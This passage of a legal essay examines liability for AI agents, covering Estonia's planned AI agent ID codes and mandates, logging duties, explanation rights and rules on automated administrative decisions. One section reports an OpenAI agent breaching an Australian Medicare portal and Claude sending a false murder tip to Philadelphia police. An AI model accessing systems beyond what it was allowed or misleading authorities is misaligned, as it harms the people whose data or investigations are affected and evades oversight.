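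The resolution was a request to "explore, analyse and consider", and it stated that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Much of the criticism treated it as a plan to grant personhood. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) reports that the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018, which had 257 signatories by 8 June. The signatories called an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018).

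The letter argues that legal personality modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, in conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. This is a good reason not to copy that model, but it does not apply to a bare capacity to hold insurance and be sued. The letter also argues that it is wrong to assume nobody can be held liable for a self-learning robot. This second argument is central, because the case for creating a new defendant is weak if the existing ones can still be sued.

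The resolution reserved electronic personality for robots that make autonomous decisions. Utrecht researchers discussing the letter on RENFORCE Blog also pointed out that even a very simple program makes decisions in some sense, and that people built every robot in the first place. The Estonian lawyers' scheme would avoid this problem. A robot would become a robot-agent when somebody registered it, just as a business becomes a company by registration, so a court would not have to measure its autonomy.

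*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, effectively ended the discussion. The group saw no need for a new legal personality, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and recommended strict liability where AI systems increase the risk of harm.

### The case for a software defendant

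The best argument for giving software legal personality is that personality is a way of organising claims and property, so it doesn't depend on whether software thinks or deserves anything. Personality already serves this purpose for ships and for a river. Maritime law has long allowed a claimant to proceed against a ship and have it sold without first finding the owner, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017.

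Suppose a legislature required anyone deploying a high-risk AI agent to register an entity for it, with its own fund and €5 million of insurance. A tenant evicted after an agent wrongly stopped her benefit would look up the registration number and sue that entity. She would have to prove that the agent's action was wrong and led to her eviction, but she would not have to find out where the error had started. If she won, the insurer would pay her and could then argue with the companies involved about who should reimburse it.

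This is an advantage because the supplier and the authority can blame each other for years, and a household with a €1,200 loss cannot afford to wait. An insurer with thousands of policies can pay for engineers and has a reason to charge more for agents that make more mistakes. The fund would also still exist if the supplier went bankrupt.

Owners might use the entity to shield themselves from liability. Gizmodo reported critics' fear that personality would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and company law gives some grounds for that fear. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that low capital and insurance were not enough to make the owner personally liable, and that raising the minimum was up to the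 legislature.

Supporters of legal personality can reply that the law should require adequate minimum capital at all times. But the right amount is hard to know, because an agent can repeat one mistake in every file it opens, whereas a taxi can injure only a few people at once. A fund that easily covers one wrong decision may be far too small if the agent makes the same mistake in ten thousand cases.

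They can also allow recourse against owners, so that a victim who exhausts the fund may claim the rest from whoever deployed the agent. This works, but it weakens the argument for legal personality. If recourse requires fault, the tenant must again prove who was careless. If it does not, the owner is strictly liable and the entity is only the first source of compensation.

An agent with legal personality would also be hard to punish. A fine on a company hurts its shareholders, and its directors may lose their jobs, whereas a fine on the agent's entity would only shrink the fund meant for victims. Higher insurance premiums can restore some pressure, but only because a person or company has to pay them. Any incentive to run the agent more safely has to reach the people who control it.

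Insurance does not require a new legal person either. When Estonia's parliament allowed delivery robots on the streets in June 2017, it required the user to carry liability insurance and put contact details on the robot, Bloomberg reported. International nuclear conventions deal with the problem of many possible defendants in a similar way. They channel claims to the plant's operator, who is liable without fault and must hold financial cover. A legislature could do the same with AI agents, which would give the tenant a single insured defendant with a budget and a minister who has to explain what happened.

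The remaining case for legal personality concerns agents that nobody admits to owning. Personality seems least likely to help there, because someone hiding their connection to an agent will not register it or pay its insurance premiums.

### Diella and Argentina's software-run companies

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant from the state's online services portal, as a "minister" for public procurement. The title did not make the software a legal person. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people eligible to sit in parliament, and a presidential decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's creation and functioning. A bidder who lost a tender because of Diella would have to bring an ordinary claim against the public body that ran the tender.

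Diella did "address" parliament that month in a video, but members could not cross-examine it. The accountable politician was Rama.

Later legal proceedings were also against people and institutions. In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state body that developed Diella, under house arrest during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging. Diella owns nothing, so the actress Anila Bisha, who had lent it her face and voice, had no reason to sue it over their continued use. She took legal action against the government in early 2026.

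Argentina's 2026 proposal for companies run by software is a more serious test, because a company already has legal personality and can hold assets. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern had already argued in 2015 that a person could set up a limited liability company in the United States, bind it to follow a program's output and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that American courts would accept this.

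Someone injured by a software-run company could at least sue the company. Argentina's existing companies act also makes directors personally liable, without limit, if they fail to act loyally and with the diligence of a good businessperson. If software replaces the directors, that protection is lost unless the legislature makes someone else liable, such as the shareholders or the person who configures the program.

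The same act makes members and controllers liable when they use a company only to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. That would cover a deliberate sham, but it might not cover an honest, underfunded company whose software makes an expensive mistake. A public authority that used such a company as a supplier could recover little from it.

### The benefits example

Under current law, the 4,000 households cannot sue the agent, since it has neither legal personality nor money. The robot-agent proposed in 2017 would not have changed this, because its limited legal capacity covered only contracts and the lawyers left keepers and manufacturers to pay compensation. Estonia's strict liability for dangerous things would not have helped much either, because it covers death, injury and damage to belongings, while these households lost money on interest and evictions.

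If a legislature made the agent a separate legal person with a fund of €1 million, and allowed claims only against that fund, each household would receive €250 on average towards a loss of €1,200. The households would bear the remaining €3.8 million in losses, and the authority that chose and deployed the agent would owe them nothing. They would be worse off than if they could bring an ordinary claim against a careless authority.

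With €5 million of insurance, the entity could pay the whole €4.8 million without any household having to prove carelessness, which is a better result than a fault rule offers. But the households would get the same money if the law made the authority itself strictly liable and required it to buy the same policy. They could then also demand an explanation from the body that had stopped their benefits.

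## Tracing an action to a person: agent identities, mandates and logs

Rules about who answers for an AI agent depend on someone being able to show which software acted, for whom and with what permission, and often nobody can. The easiest way to have an agent deal with a public service is to let it use its owner's login, and every system it reaches then treats it as the owner.

Suppose a taxpayer signs in to the tax portal and lets an agent in her browser complete her return. The agent claims €4,000 in deductions she isn't entitled to. The portal's log contains her name, the time and the figures. It would look the same if she had typed the claim herself, or if a thief had used her PINs. The tax authority therefore cannot tell from the log whether the agent made the error or she made the false claim herself and is blaming the software.

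A digital signature makes her position worse. In civil cases, such as a dispute over a contract her agent signed, Estonian procedure lets her challenge a digitally signed document only if she gives grounds to think that someone other than the signature's owner made it. She has few such grounds if the agent used her own PIN codes.

An agent that uses its owner's login has all of its owner's powers. Someone who wants help with a tax return may in effect let the agent read prescriptions and sign loan agreements. The Government of Estonia gave this as a reason for its plan to identify agents separately. It wants people to be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, or spending up to a set amount.

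### How Estonians already act for one another

Estonia can consider this because its residents have long acted for one another online under their own names. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, and state registers, banks and pharmacies file their records under it. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal essay by a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but acting as its owner requires a credential, such as an ID card with its PIN codes.

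Registers query one another over X-Road, Estonia's data exchange layer, using the personal code to specify whose record is requested. Each organisation connects through a server that signs and time-stamps its messages, so the recipient can later prove which organisation asked. The message can also name the individual user, but the recipient has to trust the sender to identify that user correctly. X-Road carries several billion queries a year, most of them between machines. Estonian registers therefore routinely answer queries from software, though less often from software acting for a private person.

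A mandate is a recorded permission that says who may act for whom, in what matters and until when. A company owner who wants an accountant to file the company's taxes opens the tax portal and chooses what the accountant may do. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. The accountant signs in with her own ID card and files the return. The portal can check that her mandate covers the filing, and its records distinguish her from the owner. If she enters a wrong figure, the tax authority can still turn to the company, and the company knows that she made the error.

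Estonia is bringing such mandates together in a central system called Pääsuke ("swallow"), which people use through the state portal. According to a legal opinion published by the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA, 2026), users can manage the mandates they have given and received, and can also rely on powers of representation that come directly from statute. They can sign mandates digitally (RIA, answers to common questions, April 2026). The system stores data about the user, the representative and the power granted (RIA, data protection terms, 2025).

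Mandates can also form chains. The guide on eesti.ee, the state portal, describes a role, designed mainly for accounting firms, that lets its holder pass a client's mandate on to the firm's employees. RIA's support staff can enter data about anybody's mandates, although they do not grant them. A complete record therefore has to show who entered a mandate as well as who gave it. AI agents that pass work to other agents would need the same kind of chain, with many more links.

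### From the June announcement to the November bill

On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal from his AI advisory board for "AI ID codes". Agents would use them to act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit. Ilves objected to press reports that bots would get legal rights, because the plan only extended the existing system of mandates to software.

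In August he described the design under discussion. A person would receive a second code in the same format as the personal code, probably starting with 9. No human's code starts with 9, because the first digit records sex and century of birth, and the digits assigned so far have not reached 9. A separate register would link the code to its owner, who would use it for all their agents. The technology entrepreneur Taavi Kotka had pointed out that a person might run dozens of agents in a day and needs one identity, separate from their own, to entrust to all of them.

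With such a code, the taxpayer could have given her agent a mandate to prepare her return but not to submit it. The agent would sign in with the code, and the portal would look up its owner, check the mandate and ask her to approve the figures. If she approved the false deduction without reading it, the record would still show that an agent had prepared it and that she had confirmed it.

The draft law went out for consultation in October with a deadline of 12 days. Practitioners, public bodies and lawyers criticised it, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). By late October the government had narrowed the plan. It had first intended to let people and companies each register several agents. Now only individuals will be able to register an agent, and only one each, and the government will see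 how that works before going further, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports.

This makes the scheme easier to run but much less useful. Companies deal with registers routinely, and an accounting firm's agent would have no code of its own. If a person's single code covers several programs, as in the August design, it will distinguish the person from the programs without showing which program acted.

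Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous as written, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, although the State Chancellery did. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told the broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, both about as secure as an ID card. An agent with weaker security and broad powers from its owner could make the whole system less secure.

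Ansper seems right about this. The personal code is safe to print on an invoice because nobody accepts it as proof of identity, and an agent code would likewise be only an identifier. Even if the register linked a code to a taxpayer, a credential would still be needed to prove that the program presenting the code is hers.

Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, told critics that the codes would not give AI agents their own identities but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, Daily Baltic reports. Her plan therefore differs from the robot-agent of 2017, which would have had limited legal capacity. Her reply does not address Ansper's objection, which was about security.

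Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026), and becomes law only if parliament, the Riigikogu, passes it. The bill is meant to make clear whether a person or their agent performed an act, and to keep agents' acts safe, controlled and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

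### A link to a person is not a liability rule

Neither the June announcement nor the stated purpose of the November bill includes a rule on who pays for what an agent does. A registered link between an agent and a person is evidence of whose agent it was, but the ordinary law of contract, tort and public administration still determines whether that person must pay.

The gap matters most when an agent goes beyond its mandate. Suppose the taxpayer lets her agent pay fees of up to €500 and a public service accepts €5,000 from it. The register would prove the agent exceeded its limit, but would not determine whether she, the service or the agent's supplier bears the extra €4,500. A sensible rule would put the loss on the service, which could have checked the mandate before taking the money. The taxpayer would bear the risk of acts within the mandate, and might then claim against the supplier.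 The Riigikogu could write this into the bill in a few lines.

Such a rule depends on services being able to check mandates reliably, and Estonia is still working on that. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project, due to run from May 2026 to April 2028, on how a public service should verify an agent's authority. The project distinguishes between accessing information, performing an action, and approval or signature by a person, and permission for one should not imply permission for another. The project also aims to make permissions revocable and actions traceable to a responsible person or organisation. If the register of codes opens long before April 2028, people may be able to register agents that many services have no common way to check.

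### Which records explain an agent's act

Even a perfect identity system would only show that the taxpayer's agent claimed the deduction. To find out why, an investigator has to reconstruct the agent's run step by step from several kinds of record, which different organisations usually hold.

| Record | What it can show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the user, the authority or the supplier caused the error | Each holds its own part |
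| Permissions | Whether the agent was allowed to act | The mandate register and the service it used |
| Tool calls and replies | What the agent sent to other systems, what came back, and in what order | Whoever ran the agent, and the systems it contacted |
| Data read | Whether the mistake was already in the source | The register or the case file |
| Model version | Whether the model had changed since testing | The supplier |

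The log has to contain what the model output at the time, because an explanation it writes afterwards is unreliable. Running the agent again with the same instructions and data after a complaint often fails to reproduce what it did. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version in question.

The organisation most at risk of having to pay often runs the agent and keeps the log, which gives it a reason to delete or alter entries. Engineers can make such tampering detectable by including in each new entry a short code computed from the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the code in the entry after it. The operator can also deposit copies with someone else. X-Road already gives part of this protection, because sender and recipient can each keep a signed copy of the messages they exchange.

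More logging puts more personal data at risk. A full log of an agent that checks benefits would contain pay slips, rent contracts and perhaps medical letters from thousands of households, and anyone who broke into it would have access to them all. Legislators therefore have to decide how much an authority must record and when it must delete the records.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the system's supplier and the organisation using it to monitor how it works. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose,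 and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were postponed in 2026 and will apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027.

Article 12 states what the logs are for but, except for remote biometric identification, does not list what they must contain. It does not mention instructions or tool calls. A supplier could record each decision and its time, leave out the step at which the agent misread a pay slip, and argue that the log is sufficient. Technical standards may settle what the logs must contain.

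Six months is also short compared with the time allowed for claiming compensation from the state, which in Estonia is generally three years from when the person learned, or should have learned, of the damage and who caused it. An authority that deletes its logs after six months may have destroyed the main evidence before a family has found a lawyer. The Act also provides for a longer period that suits the system's purpose. For a system that can stop someone's income, that should be at least as long as the limitation period.

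The Act does much less for agents that citizens use. It does not treat a person who uses AI for private purposes as a deployer, and helping people with their own tax returns is not on its list of high-risk uses. If a taxpayer's agent invents a deduction, the most useful log is probably on the supplier's servers, and the supplier's policy largely determines how long it stays there.

Estonia also has a data tracker, which shows people who has used their data in state databases, when and why. Connecting a database to it is voluntary, and only a small share are connected. A bill of July 2026, separate from the agent-code bill, would make connection compulsory, with exceptions that an authority has to justify. *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026), the bill's explanatory memorandum, explains the change. The same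 bill would let the tax authority share confidential tax data with the central mandate system, which it needs to do before it can use that system. The tracker could show a household that the benefits authority had read its tax record on 3 March, but not what the agent did with the data.

### The explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Logs are written for engineers and auditors, not for the people affected by a decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed what those people must receive in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company argued that its trade secrets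 limited what it had to disclose.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court and let it weigh the interests on both sides.

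This works well for a credit score, because the company can change one input and calculate the score again. With an AI agent, the authority might have to repeat the run many times to learn whether a different income would reliably have led to a different decision. Explaining what was "actually applied" is harder still, because an agent may follow a different path in each file. The authority can explain what happened in a given case only if it kept that case's log, so the right to an explanation gives authorities a practical reason to log more than Article 12 specifies.

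The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an authority may try to avoid it by having an official approve what the agent proposes.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A log helps an injured person only if courts treat it sensibly, and the law in England and Wales is a cautionary example. Until 2000, a prosecutor there who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was burdensome and often pointless. The courts then returned to the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

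The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover these shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted, including in cases brought by other prosecutors.

To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of faults in Horizon, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Sub-postmasters fared no better in civil cases. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his unexplained losses. In 2007 the High Court ruled that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He had no lawyer and lost, and he had to pay about £26,000 plus £321,000 in costs.

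In 2019, in a case brought by a group of sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Its call for evidence distinguished evidence generated by software from everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs.

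A presumption that machines work saves time with a clock or a speed camera, whose faults are rare and easy to test for, but it is dangerous with software whose faults only its operator can see. An AI agent can also misread a document while every component works as designed, which makes it unclear what "working properly" would mean.

The presumption belongs to English law, and Estonian courts weigh evidence freely, but agent codes could have a similar effect in practice. If the register links an agent to a taxpayer and the portal's log shows that the agent filed a false return, an official may consider the matter settled. The taxpayer would then need records she does not hold to prove that someone had stolen the agent's credential or that the portal had ignored a limit in her mandate. Before relying on such a log against a citizen, an authority should have to disclose the mandate, the system's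 known faults and who could alter its records. For claims against suppliers, the EU's new product liability rules already let courts order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect.

### Two incidents that took months to come out

Codes and mandates do little to help with an agent that nobody deliberately sent to a public authority. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government had learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

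In July, Anthropic's model Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to an October 2026 Fortune report. The tip ended up among the spam. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, and a false lead can waste much of that time in a murder investigation.

Neither agent would have carried an Estonian code, because an identity scheme covers only the software that people choose to register. A server log may show only the internet address a request came from. The developer is far more likely to hold the records that link the request to its model, so the authority depends on the developer to check them and report what it finds.

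The company that ran the agent is the most obvious defendant. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both the developer and the user of Claude, so no customer was involved. A claimant would probably have to show that the company was careless, for example by giving the agent open internet access without adequate monitoring. If a customer had set the task, the customer's instructions and the developer's safeguards would both be open to challenge.

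Even if a city proved fault, it might not recover much money. American courts often refuse to let a city recover the ordinary cost of public services, such as detectives' wages, from the person who made them necessary, unless a statute allows it. An innocent person named in a false tip would have a better claim, perhaps for defamation. Criminal offences such as hacking or making a false report usually require knowledge or intent. The law does not treat software as having either, and the software's engineers may not have had them.

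In Australia, people can sue for serious invasions of privacy under a law in force since June 2025, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. If an agent read patients' records because its developer was merely careless, this claim would probably fail. The public body that ran the portal might be held responsible for weak security. It must also warn people about serious data breaches, but it can't do so until it discovers them. A duty on developers to report such incidents within days would help more here than any register of agents.

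### The benefits example

The 4,000 households need the logs. The agent code would add nothing to their case, because nobody disputes that the authority ran the agent. A good log would show that the tax register returned €18,000 as annual income and that the agent entered it as monthly income in the next step. It would also contain the instructions and the model version. If the instructions show that the authority labelled the field badly, the households have a stronger argument that the authority was at fault. If the model version shows that the supplier changed the model after the authority tested it, the authority has a stronger argument against the supplier.

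Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the authority could not explain its decision to a household just by sending a printout of the log. If the agent stopped the benefit without an official taking part, a useful explanation might say that the system had recorded a monthly income of €18,000, and that the household would have kept its benefit if the system had recorded the correct income of €1,500. The household would then see the mistake at once, possibly before it was evicted.

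The claim could still fail if the logs are deleted too early. Suppose the authority keeps its logs for six months and a family loses its home in the eighth month. The authority can still see that it stopped the payment wrongly, and can repay the arrears. But to recover its share of the €4.8 million under a fault rule, the family must prove that a careless instruction caused the error, and it may be unable to do so without the logs.

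## When a public authority may let software decide, and how decisions are overturned

A family can usually get a stopped benefit restored without the authority's logs, though it may need them to win compensation. To get the benefit back, the family has to show that the decision to stop it was unlawful, and a pay slip may be enough.

### Legal basis and annulment

A public authority needs a law that allows it to act, because its decisions bind people whether they agree or not. This differs from the rule for private persons, who may do whatever the law does not forbid. Under section 3 of Estonia's constitution, the state may exercise power only under the constitution and laws that conform to it.

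Under Estonia's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2001), the competent authority must issue a decision on the basis of the law in force, and the decision must be proportionate. An authority with discretion must use it for the purpose the law intends and take the relevant facts into account. It must generally hear the person affected before deciding, and it must give reasons.

An administrative court can annul a decision that fails these requirements, which removes the decision's legal effect. The court does not consider whether anyone was careless, so an authority loses the case even if it tested its software for a year. Fault matters when a court decides who should bear a loss, but annulment only removes a result that the authority had no power to impose.

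An unlawful decision normally stays binding until a court annuls it or the authority withdraws it, and in Estonia people generally have only 30 days to challenge one. An error of procedure or form is not grounds for annulment if it could not have affected the outcome. For example, a household that earns too much to qualify for a benefit cannot keep it merely because the authority failed to hear the household before deciding.

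An act that the Riigikogu passed in June 2026 raises the fees for appeals to administrative courts by an average of 200 per cent, although less well-off people can still get financial aid. It also lets these courts decide clear-cut cases without a hearing, which might help someone whose income a program has plainly misread.

### Delegate or tool

The law that allows an authority to stop a benefit names the authority but seldom mentions software. Lawyers deal with this omission in two ways.

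One approach is to treat the software as a delegate. A public body may not delegate its powers unless a law permits it, so every automated decision would need a statute that lets software decide. Without one, a court could annul the decision even if its content was correct. Australian social security law comes close to this approach. It expressly allows the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as the department head's own.

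The other way is to treat the software as a tool, like a calculator. The authority then makes the decision itself using the software, delegates no power to anyone else, and needs only the ordinary legal basis. Estonia's Justice Ministry took this view in its February 2026 memorandum on a bill about automated procedure, and concluded that the authority is always responsible for the result.

The tool view is better for an injured person, because the authority cannot argue that the software exceeded its powers. But an authority needs no permission to use a tool, so on this view it could use an AI agent for any decision within its competence, including whether a child should live with foster parents. Under the delegate view, legislators would at least have to consider whether software is fit to make that decision before an authority used it.

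A different problem arises when a court looks for a human mind behind automated output, as in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent Mr Pintarich a letter that an official had produced with template software. It asked for a lump sum of about A$839,000 and described the figure as including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed, reasoning that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the letter was only the outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how authorities now work.

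Kerr's view is safer for automated government. If a decision needs a mental process, people cannot rely on a favourable letter from a machine, and an authority could tell someone whose benefit had stopped that there was no decision to annul. The tool view avoids both problems. The output is the authority's decision because the authority used the software to produce it, whether or not an official thought about the case.

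### The felling permits

The Estonian Supreme Court considered automated decisions in case 3-21-979 in 2023. A forest owner who wants to fell trees notifies the Environmental Board, and the board's registration of the notice serves as a permit. The board's information system had registered the disputed notices automatically, within seconds.

The court ruled against the board because the system had not considered how the felling would affect the environment in that particular place, as the board was required to do. The court did not forbid automatic permits as such. An authority may let software decide if the software takes into account everything the law makes relevant, and an official has to take over when it cannot.

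The permits would have been equally unlawful if an official had spent a week on the notices and ignored the same effects, so speed was not the defect. The judgment fits the tool view, since the court held automated permits to the same standard as an official's work.

It is less obvious how software can exercise discretion. Ivo Pilving, who chairs the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, offered one explanation to parliament's constitutional committee on 2 June 2026, according to minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026). Pilving said that software already handles some elements of discretion in felling permits, and that officials do not decide from scratch either, because they follow guidelines. On this account, the authority does part of its weighing when it writes the guidelines, and the software then applies them.

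This argument is convincing for ordinary cases, but the law gives authorities discretion partly to deal with unusual ones. An official can notice something in a file that the guidelines do not mention and depart from them, whereas a program with fixed rules can only react to what its authors anticipated.

### How Estonia's rule on discretion changed

The Justice Ministry drafted general rules on automated decisions in 2021. They led to a bill, 634 SE, which lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2023. Late in 2025, the ministry sent out a new draft that gave authorities a general power to automate decisions, with no separate limit for discretionary ones.

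The law faculty at the University of Tartu objected to the draft in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), an opinion dated 6 February. The faculty warned that the draft would significantly affect fundamental rights and that the ministry's explanatory memorandum had not paid them enough attention. The opinion came late because the ministry had asked for comments during the exam period.

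The government added a limit before it sent the bill to parliament as 866 SE. Authorities would need a special law (a statute on the particular subject) to automate a decision that involved discretion or an undefined legal concept. An undefined legal concept is a statutory term, such as "good cause" or "suitable housing", that someone has to interpret before applying.

The justice minister then reconsidered the term "undefined concepts". Illimar Pärnamägi, who heads the ministry's public law division, told the committee that the term was unusual in legislation and itself somewhat undefined, according to the Riigikogu's minutes. Many words in statutes leave room for interpretation, so authorities could have faced endless disputes about whether they needed a special law.

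Isamaa, a conservative party, instead wanted to ban automated decisions wherever discretion or an undefined concept was involved. Helir-Valdor Seeder, who presented the amendment, argued that a person, not a machine, must make such decisions. Pärnamägi replied that most official decisions probably fall into this group, although nobody has exact figures, so the ban would prevent authorities from automating most of their work. Seeder conceded much of this but still wanted the principle in the law.

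Pilving also opposed the ban. He said that other European countries have similar restrictions, but that Estonia had been bolder in trying out automation and might lose its lead. He urged the committee to be "moderately bold". He thought it mattered more whether people could put their case and be heard than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The discussion remained rather abstract. When committee member Pipi-Liis Siemann asked for examples of discretionary decisions that a machine could make, Pärnamägi answered that in principle machines could make them in any field. The committee might have learned more from a specific example, such as a housing grant that an authority may reduce in cases of hardship.

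On 4 June, the committee approved the ministry's narrower wording by six votes to none, with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's ban by six to one (Riigikogu, 2026). Under the approved wording, an authority may issue a discretionary decision without a person's direct intervention only in the cases and by the procedure that a special law lays down.

| Version | Discretion | Undefined legal concepts |
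|---|---|---|
| Consultation draft, late 2025 | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Government's bill | Special law needed | Special law needed |
| Isamaa's amendment | Banned | Banned |
| Committee's text, 4 June 2026 | Special law needed | No special law needed |

The committee recommended a second reading on 10 June and a final vote a week later. Parliament passed the bill on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions, as the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026) records.

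The committee's text is stricter than the Supreme Court's judgment. The court would have let an authority automate discretionary decisions under the general law if its software took account of everything relevant. The text also requires parliament's prior agreement. Pärnamägi told the committee that legislators would have to go through the sectoral laws one by one. This brings back part of the delegate view because software needs its own authorisation to make discretionary decisions, even though the ministry regards it as a tool.

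The compromise seems sensible, because a good reason to automate felling permits does little to justify automating decisions on foster care. Much will depend on how the special laws are written. Parliament could follow the wording of the compromise but defeat its purpose by passing a single sentence that allows an authority to automate everything it does.

### What a person can demand

Bill 866 SE also gave the people affected the right to be heard and the right to ask for contact with a person acting for the authority. The authority has to tell them that the procedure is automated, label the decision accordingly and give reasons. If they appeal to the authority, a person must decide the appeal.

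The bill gave these rights to a party to the proceedings "or" an applicant. The committee replaced "or" with "and" to make clear that the authority must inform both.

The rule on appeals is probably the most valuable of these protections, because a person can look at the pay slip, while the program that made the mistake would be likely to repeat it. However, a program can issue decisions much faster than staff can review them, so an authority that saves ten posts by automating may need some of them back for appeals.

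Another dispute concerned the electronic seal, a digital mark that shows which institution issued a document and whether anyone has altered it since. An early version of the bill required a seal on every automated decision. The ministry removed the requirement because the *Administrative Procedure Act* already regulated seals, and the Supreme Court asked parliament to put it back. Pilving gave the example of parents who apply for a kindergarten place and get a reply that looks like ordinary correspondence. They may not realise that it is a final decision and may miss the deadline for challenging it.

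Pärnamägi used a motor vehicle tax decision to explain the ministry's resistance. Such a decision is first recorded as data in a register, which shows its content, the taxpayer, the date and the payment deadlines, and it is valid in that form. The system creates and seals a document only when somebody downloads the decision. According to the Riigikogu's minutes, sealing every decision immediately might require considerable new development, and no one had assessed the cost in detail.

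The committee sided with the court by six votes to one. The committee's text requires a seal unless the law allows the authority to notify the person informally. This requirement matters to someone who wants to challenge a decision. A seal added at download proves only what the register contained that day, which may be months after the decision. Unless the register keeps a reliable history of changes, the person cannot show what it contained in between.

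### Germany and the GDPR

Since 2017, Germany has had a general rule in § 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment where courts defer to its own evaluation, for instance when examiners grade a paper. The section also treats the output of a fully automatic procedure as a decision, which settles for Germany the question that divided the judges in *Pintarich*.

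The German rule is stricter than the Estonian one for simple decisions. A German authority needs a legal provision even to automate a calculation with only one lawful result, while an Estonian authority needs a special law only to automate discretionary decisions. The two rules are more similar on interpretation than they appear. German courts normally conduct a full review of how an authority interprets an undefined legal concept, so such a concept does not by itself create a margin of assessment, and § 35a does not rule out automating its interpretation.

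For benefits, a separate provision in Germany's social code allows fully automatic decisions if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. An authority that uses them must also consider relevant facts that the person has reported but the automatic procedure would miss. For example, a claimant who writes "I lost my job in March" in a free-text box should not lose money because the program processes only the numbers.

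These national rules are subject to EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Public authorities mostly rely on the exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises, which applies only if that law also protects the person's rights and interests. Estonia's rights to a hearing and to human contact are protections of this kind. It is less clear whether a general act on procedure counts as authorisation for stopping a particular benefit, so an explicit rule in the benefits law would be safer.

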